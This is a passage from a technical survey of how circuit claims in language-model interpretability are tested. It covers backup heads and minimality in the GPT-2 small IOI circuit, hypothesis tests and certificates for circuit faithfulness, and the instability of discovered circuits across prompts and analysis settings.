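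Ablating one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both the main heads, because the backups compensate for their loss, and the backups, because they are not needed while the main heads are intact. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in every measurement of single heads in the intact model.

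The paper's own method ablates each candidate head twice:

backup score = effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers − effect of ablating it in the intact model

As a control, the experimenters replaced the name movers with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The ranking then identified the backups no better than chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Adding the heads identified by the method to a circuit that lacked them reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the method needs the main heads as input, so it cannot find backups for a part that nobody has discovered.

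### The test for superfluous heads

In the two-pathway example, removing any single part of the full circuit changes nothing, because the other pathway takes over. A test that removed one part at a time would call every part superfluous. The minimality criterion avoids this by letting the researcher remove other heads first:

minimality score of head v under K = | F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K) |

A circuit is minimal if, for every head v, there is a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v after removing K substantially changes the circuit's performance. K is needed because a circuit can contain redundant parts. If C₁ and C₂ can each produce the behaviour alone, removing a head from C₁ may have little effect until C₂ has also been removed.

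All 26 heads of the IOI circuit passed, with scores of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Five examples show how uneven the scores are:

| Head tested | Heads removed first | Logit difference before → after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 → 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 → 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 → 2.26 | 10% |
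| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 → 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | All other name movers, including backups and negatives | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

Once the other two name movers are gone, removing head 9.6 raises the logit difference. The head still passes as needed because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The change of 0.04 at the bottom of the table could be too small to distinguish from chance, and the 1% threshold does not test for this.

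The minimality test is also lenient because it needs only one suitable K, whereas completeness has to hold for every K. Searching more subsets therefore makes minimality easier to pass and completeness harder. Finding no damaging subset is only as convincing as the search was thorough, and a high minimality score is weaker evidence if the researcher tried many subsets to get it.

Backup heads complicate both criteria. A circuit that omits them fails completeness as soon as K contains the name movers, while a circuit that includes them has heads that pass minimality only after an ablation that never happens in ordinary use. Whether they belong depends on what the circuit is claimed to explain. An account of how GPT-2 small normally chooses "Mary" can reasonably leave them out because they do almost nothing in the intact model, but a prediction of what the model will do after someone disables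 its name movers has to include them. *The Hydra Effect* raises the same problem about whether to assign responsibility to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate for its loss.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit instead and check whether the rest of the model can manage without it. Neither result implies the other:

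| Structure of the model | Circuit tested | Only the circuit kept | Only the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two pathways is enough | One pathway | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |
| Two parts are both required | One part | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |

The single pathway is sufficient but not necessary, and the single part is necessary but not sufficient.

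*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this reasoning to whole circuits by treating them as combinations of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every edge into the OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate, since cutting one input to an AND gate disables it. For a model with one AND gate and one OR gate, each with two inputs, both circuits have three edges, but a full description needs all four.

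The paper also generalizes Heimersheim and Nanda's point about the direction of patching by proving that noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates. Since most discovery algorithms rely on noising, the circuits they find will tend to lack alternative pathways.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test removes a set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and it includes the sufficiency and necessity tests as extreme cases. If K is empty, it is the sufficiency test. If K is the whole circuit, it compares an empty circuit with a model that has lost all the circuit's heads, and the gap is small only if the model can no longer do the task either. Some later papers use "completeness" for the necessity test alone, so completeness scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

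### Sufficient but not necessary: a sparse transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use the narrower sense in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. It is much smaller than GPT-2 small, with a residual stream 256 numbers wide. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

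For each of 16 prompts, they searched for a small set of neurons that reproduces the model's prediction of the next word. They then measured the word's probability, as a share of its probability in the full model, with every other neuron set to zero and with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached 95% on the sufficiency test within 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. The necessity results varied far more:

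| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Probability kept by circuit alone | Probability left without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cry" | 15 | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| "eat" | 11 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| "read" | 10 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| "mirror" | 3 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

Three neurons are enough for the model to finish "She brushed her hair and looked in the" with "mirror", but the model usually still does so without them. Even removing circuits of 50 neurons left the probability of "mirror" or "read" above a fifth of its original value. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways.

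Removing the three neurons seems to have little effect on "mirror" partly because the effect is measured in probability. The full model gives the word a probability of 99.9%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Without the neurons, the probability is still about 90%, but the odds are only about 9 to 1, so the neurons matter a good deal on a logit scale. "Read" is a clearer case of redundancy, because its probability started further from 100%, at 89%, and fell to 53%.

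For "cry", by contrast, removing just three neurons cut the probability to less than a fifth, but the circuit needed 15 neurons to reproduce 95% of the original probability. Removing 11 random neurons left the prediction of "eat" almost unchanged, so the effects are specific to the chosen neurons. But each circuit was selected and scored on the same single prompt, so these results don't show whether it would work on another sentence with the same ending.

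### A circuit of up to 189 heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the criteria to models with three to four billion parameters, at least 24 times as many as GPT-2 small. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Here the prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. In this account, "reader" heads find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels, while "brake" heads, like the negative name movers, push against the label that appeared most recently.

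Their main measure is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, which is on the same scale as the logit difference. They kept the named heads, replaced the output of all others at the final position and left earlier positions intact. The test therefore covers only the last stage of the process. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, the result depended on both the replacement value and the number of heads kept:

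| Heads kept | Replacement for the other heads | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | None | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 named heads | Mean over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| None | Mean over ordinary text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 named heads | Output on a matched prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| None | Output on a matched prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | Output on a matched prompt | 2.40 | 1.44 |

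When the replacement values were means over ordinary text, keeping the named heads was no better than keeping none, so the test provided no evidence either way. When the values came from matched prompts, keeping the 79 heads was clearly better than keeping none but fell well short of the intact model. The result also depended on how the prompts were matched. In an earlier version, the replacement values came from the same sentences under a different pair of labels, and the 79 heads appeared to exceed the intact model by 0.49 on symbol labels. After Gao and Gao corrected this, the heads fell 0.28 short.

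They judge the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers does not reduce performance. By Wang and colleagues' definition, however, the circuit is incomplete even when K is empty. Its score is more than twice the model's on both kinds of label, which is further from the model's score than the 79-head circuit's. The omitted heads do affect the behaviour, mainly by suppressing it.

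The circuit also fails the simplest test of minimality. Removing the most important reader lowers performance by only 0.09, whereas removing 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74 and removing 20 random heads from the same layers does not lower it. Gao and Gao did not run the conditional test, in which a head can count as needed if removing it matters after others have been removed.

No head adds more than 0.2 directly to the score, so a score of 1.3 needs at least seven heads working together, like inputs to an ADDER gate. Backups are therefore not the main explanation here. After removing 17 of the 20 readers, Gao and Gao multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, which recovered about half the loss on rare-word labels and very little on symbols. The other 17 must carry information that those three lack, even though removing any one of them barely affects the model.

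## Statistical tests: could the result be due to chance

A high faithfulness score means little if many other circuits would have scored as well. To check for this, researchers state a null hypothesis, under which the circuit is nothing special. They then calculate the p-value, which is how often a result at least as extreme would occur if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 0.05, they reject the null hypothesis.

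A low p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis the researcher chose. It is not the probability that the circuit claim is false. It also does not measure how probable the result would be if the claim were true, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

### Choosing the comparison

The simplest test compares the circuit with random sets of the same number of edges. Many edges in such a set aren't on a complete path from the model's input to its output. An edge from head 5.5 to head 8.6, for example, can't carry information about Mary and John if the set contains no route from the input to head 5.5. A low p-value on this test may therefore show little more than that the circuit's edges form complete paths.

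Random circuits that connect the input to the output are harder to beat, because information about the names can at least reach the last word. A low p-value against them shows that the tested circuit's particular routes matter.

When researchers compare the circuit with the full model, the null hypothesis is instead that the two perform equally well, so a low p-value is evidence against the circuit. The circuit passes if the p-value is high, but the p-value can also be high because the researchers tested too few prompts.

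In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared circuits with the full model and with connected random circuits. They built each random circuit by adding paths from random walks through the model's graph, from input to output, until the circuit had the required number of edges.

They tested six circuits. Two are synthetic circuits in models that the Tracr compiler built from short programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". Researchers discovered the other four in trained models: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, and an induction circuit in a two-layer model. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

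### Tests against an ideal circuit

The equivalence test is based on the idea that if a circuit reproduces the model, each should get the higher score on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis allows a margin of 10 percentage points:

| P(circuit scores higher than model) − 0.5 | < 0.1

The statistic is the distance between 50% and the share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the true share were 60%, the edge of the allowed range.

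With only five prompts, no circuit can fail this test, because even one that scores lower than the model on all five gets a p-value of 0.088. With enough prompts, a circuit whose true share is even slightly outside the range will almost certainly fail. Without the margin, nearly every circuit would fail given enough prompts, since a circuit that omits most of the model is unlikely to match it exactly. For example, a true share of 49% is impossible to distinguish from 50% on 100 prompts, but on 100,000 prompts it is more than six standard errors away.

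The test also doesn't account for how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt. A circuit that always scored 3.499 would fail, while one that scored 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would pass.

The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the complement's score is unrelated to the model's, as it should be if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues measure the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. They then shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times and recompute HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the original pairing.

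Passing doesn't prove that the complement can't do the task. A complement that favoured "Mary" by exactly 3 on every prompt would be doing the task well, but it would still pass because a constant score is independent of the model's score. A complement that can't do the task could also fail, for example if rare names lowered both its score and the model's.

The minimality test looks for superfluous edges, meaning edges whose removal hardly changes the circuit's score. To decide what counts as "hardly", Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges. They repeat this 10,000 times for the circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that it matters more than most of these dummy edges:

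P(removing the real edge changes the score more than removing a dummy edge) > 0.9

If the test rejects the null hypothesis for even one edge, the circuit is not minimal. Testing 100 edges gives 100 chances of a false alarm, so the test divides the 0.05 limit by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction).

This benchmark is less arbitrary than Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold, and it requires no search through subsets. But it removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so the edges of a backup head can look superfluous. The assumption about the dummy edges may also be wrong, because extra edges can change the IOI circuit's score considerably. If the dummy edges have real effects, useful edges will look unimportant beside them.

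### Tests against random circuits

Shi and colleagues call these three tests stringent and add two looser ones, which measure faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, averaged over prompts.

The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one at most 90% of the time. Beating 95 of the 100 gives a p-value of 0.058 and beating 96 gives 0.024, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass. The researcher can make the test harder to pass by giving the random circuits more edges.

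The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. The null hypothesis is that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit at most 90% of the time. The random circuits can come from the edges outside the circuit or from the whole model. Those from the whole model may share edges with the circuit.

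### Results for the six circuits

For equivalence, the table gives the share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher than the model. For sufficiency, it gives the size of the random circuits that the circuit outperformed, as a share of the full model. Shi and colleagues report the looser tests for the discovered circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Sufficiency | Partial necessity: complement | Partial necessity: whole model |
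|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion (synthetic) | Pass | Pass (p = 1.00) | Pass | – | – | – |
| Reversal (synthetic) | Pass | Pass (p = 1.00) | Pass | – | – | – |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (p = 0.67) | Pass | Pass (30%) | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail | Pass (90%) | Pass | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail | Pass (90%) | Pass | Pass |
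| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear | Pass (30%) | Pass | Fail |

The synthetic circuits pass equivalence by definition because they perform identically to their models, and the test can't handle the resulting ties. The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results count it as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and synthetic circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the dummy edges.

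All four discovered circuits fail the equivalence test by a wide margin, so very large samples don't explain the failures. The IOI circuit comes closest, but a true share of 24% would be far below the 40% minimum that the test allows. The share doesn't measure how far the circuit's scores fall short.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much the failures of minimality matter by removing edges from each circuit one after another, starting with those that had the least effect. They state in the introduction that two of the circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximate the model. In the detailed results, the figure is about 20% for IOI and about 50% for greater-than. Removing more edges from the IOI circuit sometimes improved its faithfulness, and they cite the negative name movers as an example of the complexity behind this.

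The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that keep 90% of the model, but this is weak evidence because even a random circuit that large can be very likely to lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it will keep all 100 only about once in 38,000 tries. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to define an ideal result. If a circuit is exactly what the model needs, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it contains the whole circuit. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two performed similarly on the sufficiency test.

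In the partial necessity test, ablating the circuit for IOI or greater-than did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from another prompt, but not when they were zeros. This may be because replacing everything gives the model's normal output for the other prompt, in which neither "Mary" nor "John" appears and neither has a clear advantage. Replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may favour the wrong name. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

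### Why beating random circuits is a low bar

Even a mediocre search for parts that affect the task should find a circuit that beats 96 random ones, so a fair comparison would use the same search to find circuits under the null hypothesis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a comparison of this kind. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for false alarms, so some regions appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the 0.05 level would similarly produce about seven false alarms if no head mattered.

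For a neural network, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a model with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher runs the full analysis on it, including the search, and checks whether the result for the trained model is any better. The p-value can't be smaller than 1 ÷ (B + 1), where B is the number of random models, so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20. Randomising only one block of the model tests whether a finding depends on that block, and using a checkpoint from partway through training tests whether it depends on later training.

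*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice in circuit research. It warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not with a randomised network, and calls ruling out such artefacts "a low bar". A circuit can meet this standard and still be no better than a rival circuit in the same trained model, or than the circuits for other tasks that Li and Subramani used for comparison.

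### Reporting the size of the effect

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure either one alone. In the independence test, the induction, IOI and docstring circuits all had an HSIC of 0.001, but their p-values were 0.67, 0.01 and 0.01. HSIC values for different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but these results show that whether a circuit passes depends on more than its HSIC. The induction data consisted of only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences. The induction circuit may have passed because there was too little evidence to fail it.

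A confidence interval is more informative because it gives both an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) calculated intervals for IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Asiaee copied the heads' activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one and scored each circuit by the share of the original logit difference this restored.

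These intervals also need to be wider if researchers check the results as they come in. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of prompts beforehand. Someone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good has many opportunities to mistake chance for a real effect. One solution is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible stopping points. With 2,000 prompts, this widens a simple interval from ±0.03 to ±0.07.

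Asiaee gets much narrower intervals with a method based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method discards any value for which the gambler reaches 20. The interval for the IOI circuits shrinks to about ±0.005 because the method takes advantage of how little the scores vary.

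All the circuits restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the logit difference. Three name movers alone restored 96.4%, and 110 prompts were enough to certify that their true score was at least 90%, yet nobody claims that three heads are the whole IOI circuit. Activations copied from the normal prompt already contain the results of the earlier steps, so the experiment doesn't test how the model computes them. The method also needs a score with fixed limits, so it counts anything above 100% as 100% and can't detect the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee acknowledges that precise estimates don't guarantee that the measure captures the mechanism.

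### How much data a claim needs

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a circuit's true score is above some threshold. The closer the score is to the threshold, the narrower the interval has to be. For scores between 0 and 1 and a number of prompts fixed beforehand, Asiaee gives this formula:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here n is the number of prompts, δ is the allowed error rate and ε is half the width of the interval. With an error rate of 5%, an interval of ±0.10 needs 185 prompts and one of ±0.02 needs 4,612. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the interval's width, so certifying a score 0.02 above the threshold takes about 25 times as many prompts as certifying one 0.10 above it.

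He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, show that better statistics can't avoid this cost. They define a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the error rate below α, whatever the truth is. Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least this many trials:

minimum number of trials = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ D*

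D* measures how much information an average trial provides against the closest alternative that would make the claim false. When each trial either succeeds or fails, D* is the KL divergence between the true success rate and the threshold, and it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them when that gap is small. With a threshold of 0.80 and α = 0.05, the minimum is 82 trials for a true rate of 0.90 and 2,335 for a true rate of 0.82. The second gap is one-fifth of the first, so the square law predicts 25 times as many trials. The actual ratio is about 29 because the law is only approximate for a gap as large as 0.10.

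He and colleagues tested the law on small recurrent networks, with a threshold of 0.90. Halving the gap roughly quadrupled the cost:

| Gap | Theoretical minimum | Median trials used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.02 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 0.01 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.005 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

They also applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Each trial copies in the outputs of a few heads at the last token of another prompt, in which the other name is repeated. The trial succeeds if the model switches to that prompt's answer. The best set of three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, and certifying that some set of at most three heads exceeds 90% took a median of 93,916 trials. In a model of the same design trained from a different random seed, the best pair of heads succeeded 96.3% of the time, and certifying that some set of at most two heads exceeds 90% took a median of 528 trials.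 GPT-2 small needed more trials because its success rate is very close to the 90% threshold, so the larger number doesn't mean that its circuit is worse.

A researcher could certify a claim in few trials by setting the threshold well below a score already measured. To guard against this in their tests on larger language models, He et al. recorded the claims and the number of trials they expected each to need before the main experiment. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of those needed a number of trials within the predicted range.

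Many researchers instead estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues simulated this method for claims that were false by half a percentage point, with over a hundred candidate sets of heads in each model. The simple estimate supported the false claim 38% of the time on 100 prompts and 16% of the time on 2,000 prompts, because with so many candidates, one is likely to exceed the threshold by luck. Their certificates made no such errors in 3,600 tests.

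The number of trials needed also depends on the form of the claim. A researcher can show that some set of three heads is enough by finding one example, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair. In SmolLM2 360M, a model about three times the size of GPT-2 small, certifying a three-head set for IOI took 216 trials, ruling out the individual heads took 960, and ruling out the pairs took 233,210. Evidence that a circuit is as small as possible can therefore require about a thousand times as many trials as evidence that it works.

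He et al. certified three S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), while Asiaee certified three name movers. These results don't conflict, because each certificate applies only to its own experiment and neither set is the definitive three-head circuit for IOI. He et al. use prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, so their experiment picks out heads that pass on that information.

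More data doesn't help when D* is zero, which happens when the claim and a rival predict exactly the same results. For example, the model's answers on ordinary IOI sentences can't show whether the S-inhibition heads pass on a name or its position, however many prompts are tested.

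## Stability and rivals: would another analysis find the same circuit

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit outperform random circuits, but a second researcher searching for the circuit might still find different heads. The two researchers may have used different prompts, in which case their results should converge as both use more prompts. They may have chosen different settings, such as the ablation method or discovery algorithm, in which case more prompts won't help. Or GPT-2 small may contain several circuits that can each do the task, and each researcher found a different one.

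### Jaccard overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = number of edges in both circuits ÷ number of edges in either

Suppose one circuit has the edges a, b, c and d, and another has c, d, e and f. They share two of the six distinct edges, so their overlap is 33%, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. If two circuits of equal size have an overlap of 67%, each contains 80% of the other's edges.

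Overlap also depends on the circuits' sizes. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit overlaps with it by only 1%. Chance has a much smaller effect because GPT-2 small has many edges. Two random 200-edge circuits share about one edge on average, an overlap of 0.3%.

The overlap between two circuits doesn't establish whether they work the same way. In IOI, heads 0.1 and 0.10 are both duplicate token heads. If one analysis selects only 0.1 and another selects only 0.10, the two circuits share no edges at that stage but may do the same thing there. Conversely, a circuit that loses one essential edge out of 100 still overlaps 99% with the original but may no longer work.

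### Different prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate that varies with the sample of prompts. Algorithms such as EAP-IG score every edge on every prompt, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. To see how much an edge's effect varies across prompts, Méloux and colleagues measured it exactly in GPT-2 small by patching one edge at a time. On IOI and greater-than, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. For EAP's gradient-based estimates of the effect, it was often larger than the mean.

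If an edge's effect has a standard deviation across prompts of half its mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty in that mean to about 5%, so a strong edge is unlikely to drop out of the circuit. An edge near the cut-off is much less secure, because a slight change in its average can add or remove it.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on many versions of each dataset. For bootstrap resampling, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They also generated new prompts and paraphrased existing ones. The table gives the mean overlap between pairs of circuits and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

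| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |

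The perfect score for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small means little, because the circuit EAP-IG finds with its default settings has only one edge. The low scores for Llama-3.2-1B, a model about ten times the size, also need careful interpretation. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 80% of prompts explains the model poorly, and disagreement among such circuits is better evidence about the discovery method than about how many mechanisms the model has.

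Fresh prompts gave more consistent circuits than resampled ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error on IOI also fell from 66% to 15% between the two experiments, so they probably differed in more than the resampling.

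Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small don't meet this standard. Méloux and colleagues also stress that instability doesn't prove that a model has several adequate circuits, since some of it may come from small samples or errors in the estimated scores.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that better estimates can remove some of this variance. EAP-IG moves the input from a corrupted prompt to a normal one in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies this average by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step and adds up the results. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in a first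 step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in a second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives a score of 3 × 1.0 = 3, while CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. The large gradient counts for less under CEAP because the activation changed little in that step.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives a higher score to the branch whose patching changes the output more, and that EAP-IG can get this order wrong. They also compared the circuits each method found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful, so the extra stability didn't come from picking irrelevant edges.

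### Different wordings

Analyses can disagree because their prompts are worded differently, and more data does not remove this disagreement. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts from several templates and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The circuits fell into two groups according to their templates, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. A researcher who averages over both groups gets a very stable mixture that may not describe either group.

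This is compatible with the high overlap Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging can cancel out differences between individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be infeasible to find one circuit that covers every phrasing of a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Training models with sparse weights, which tends to produce more compact circuits, did not clearly solve the problem. However, their evidence is about edges. The model might use different heads to do the same work on the two groups of templates, in which case a single account of the algorithm could still cover both. In practice, a claim about a published circuit should list the templates it is based on.

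### A guarantee against edits to the prompts

*Certified Circuits* uses resampling to give a guarantee about which edges are in the final circuit. The procedure deletes each prompt with a fixed probability, runs a discovery algorithm on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies an edge as in the final circuit if the edge appears in nearly all the resulting circuits, and as out if it appears in hardly any. It also leaves out the edges in between, but doesn't certify them either way.

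The guarantee follows from a simple observation. Suppose someone edits r prompts in the original dataset. Any random subset that happens to exclude all r of them is the same as before, so the discovery algorithm returns the same circuit. With a deletion probability of p, this happens in a share pʳ of the subsets. The edits can therefore change an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the edge started with a share above τ, it is sure to keep a majority as long as

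τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.90 and p was 0.95. Nine edits can reduce the edge's share from 0.90 to no lower than 0.53, but a tenth could take it just below half. The guarantee therefore covers up to nine additions, deletions or substitutions in a set of 100 prompts, even if the new prompts are unrelated to the task.

The paper's theorem states that a certified edge would receive the same certificate after the edits, but its proof shows only that the edge would keep its majority. In the example, an edge whose share fell to 0.53 would still win the vote but no longer reach the 0.90 needed for a certificate.

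The largest guarantees are also hard to interpret. *Certified Circuits* uses a deletion probability of 0.99 to cover between 42 and 59 edits. A subset drawn from 100 prompts then contains one prompt on average, and more than a third of subsets should be empty.

The method makes circuits smaller. On IOI, EAP-IG needed 30% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy, while the certified circuit needed 12.9%. Both scored 100% on new prompts from the same templates. On greater-than, EAP-IG needed 4% of the edges and the certified circuit needed 1%. But the certified IOI circuit in GPT-2 small still has about 4,200 edges. The guarantee also assumes that the discovery algorithm and its settings stay the same, so a researcher using another algorithm could find and certify a different circuit.

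### Different settings

Méloux and colleagues also changed the settings while keeping the prompts fixed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the default version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 20 edges with an error of 11%. A version that interpolates between activations instead of inputs found five edges, only one of them among the 20, with an error of 10%. Plain EAP found 12 edges, nine of them among the 20, also with an error of 10%. Because the prompts were the same and the errors were similar, neither is a reason to prefer one of these circuits.

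The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Within each layer, ACDC tests the heads' edges in order of head number, which is an arbitrary label. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled this order and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

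Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran the most systematic test, again on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The test varied seven settings: the discovery objective, the ablation, the source of the corrupted activations, the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt wording and the random seed used to pick the prompts. Every option came from published code, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

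The plan had 18,480 combinations. One discovery objective crashed on every attempt, and about half of the remaining combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold, which left 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine claims, based on whether most of it was in early, middle or late layers and whether its size was "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed". In 73.2% of pairs of analyses, the claims differed.

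| Condition | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All settings vary | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The choice of prompts, which the random seed controls, made almost no difference to these broad claims. Standardising the evaluation metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any of the other six settings, but well over half of the pairs still disagreed.
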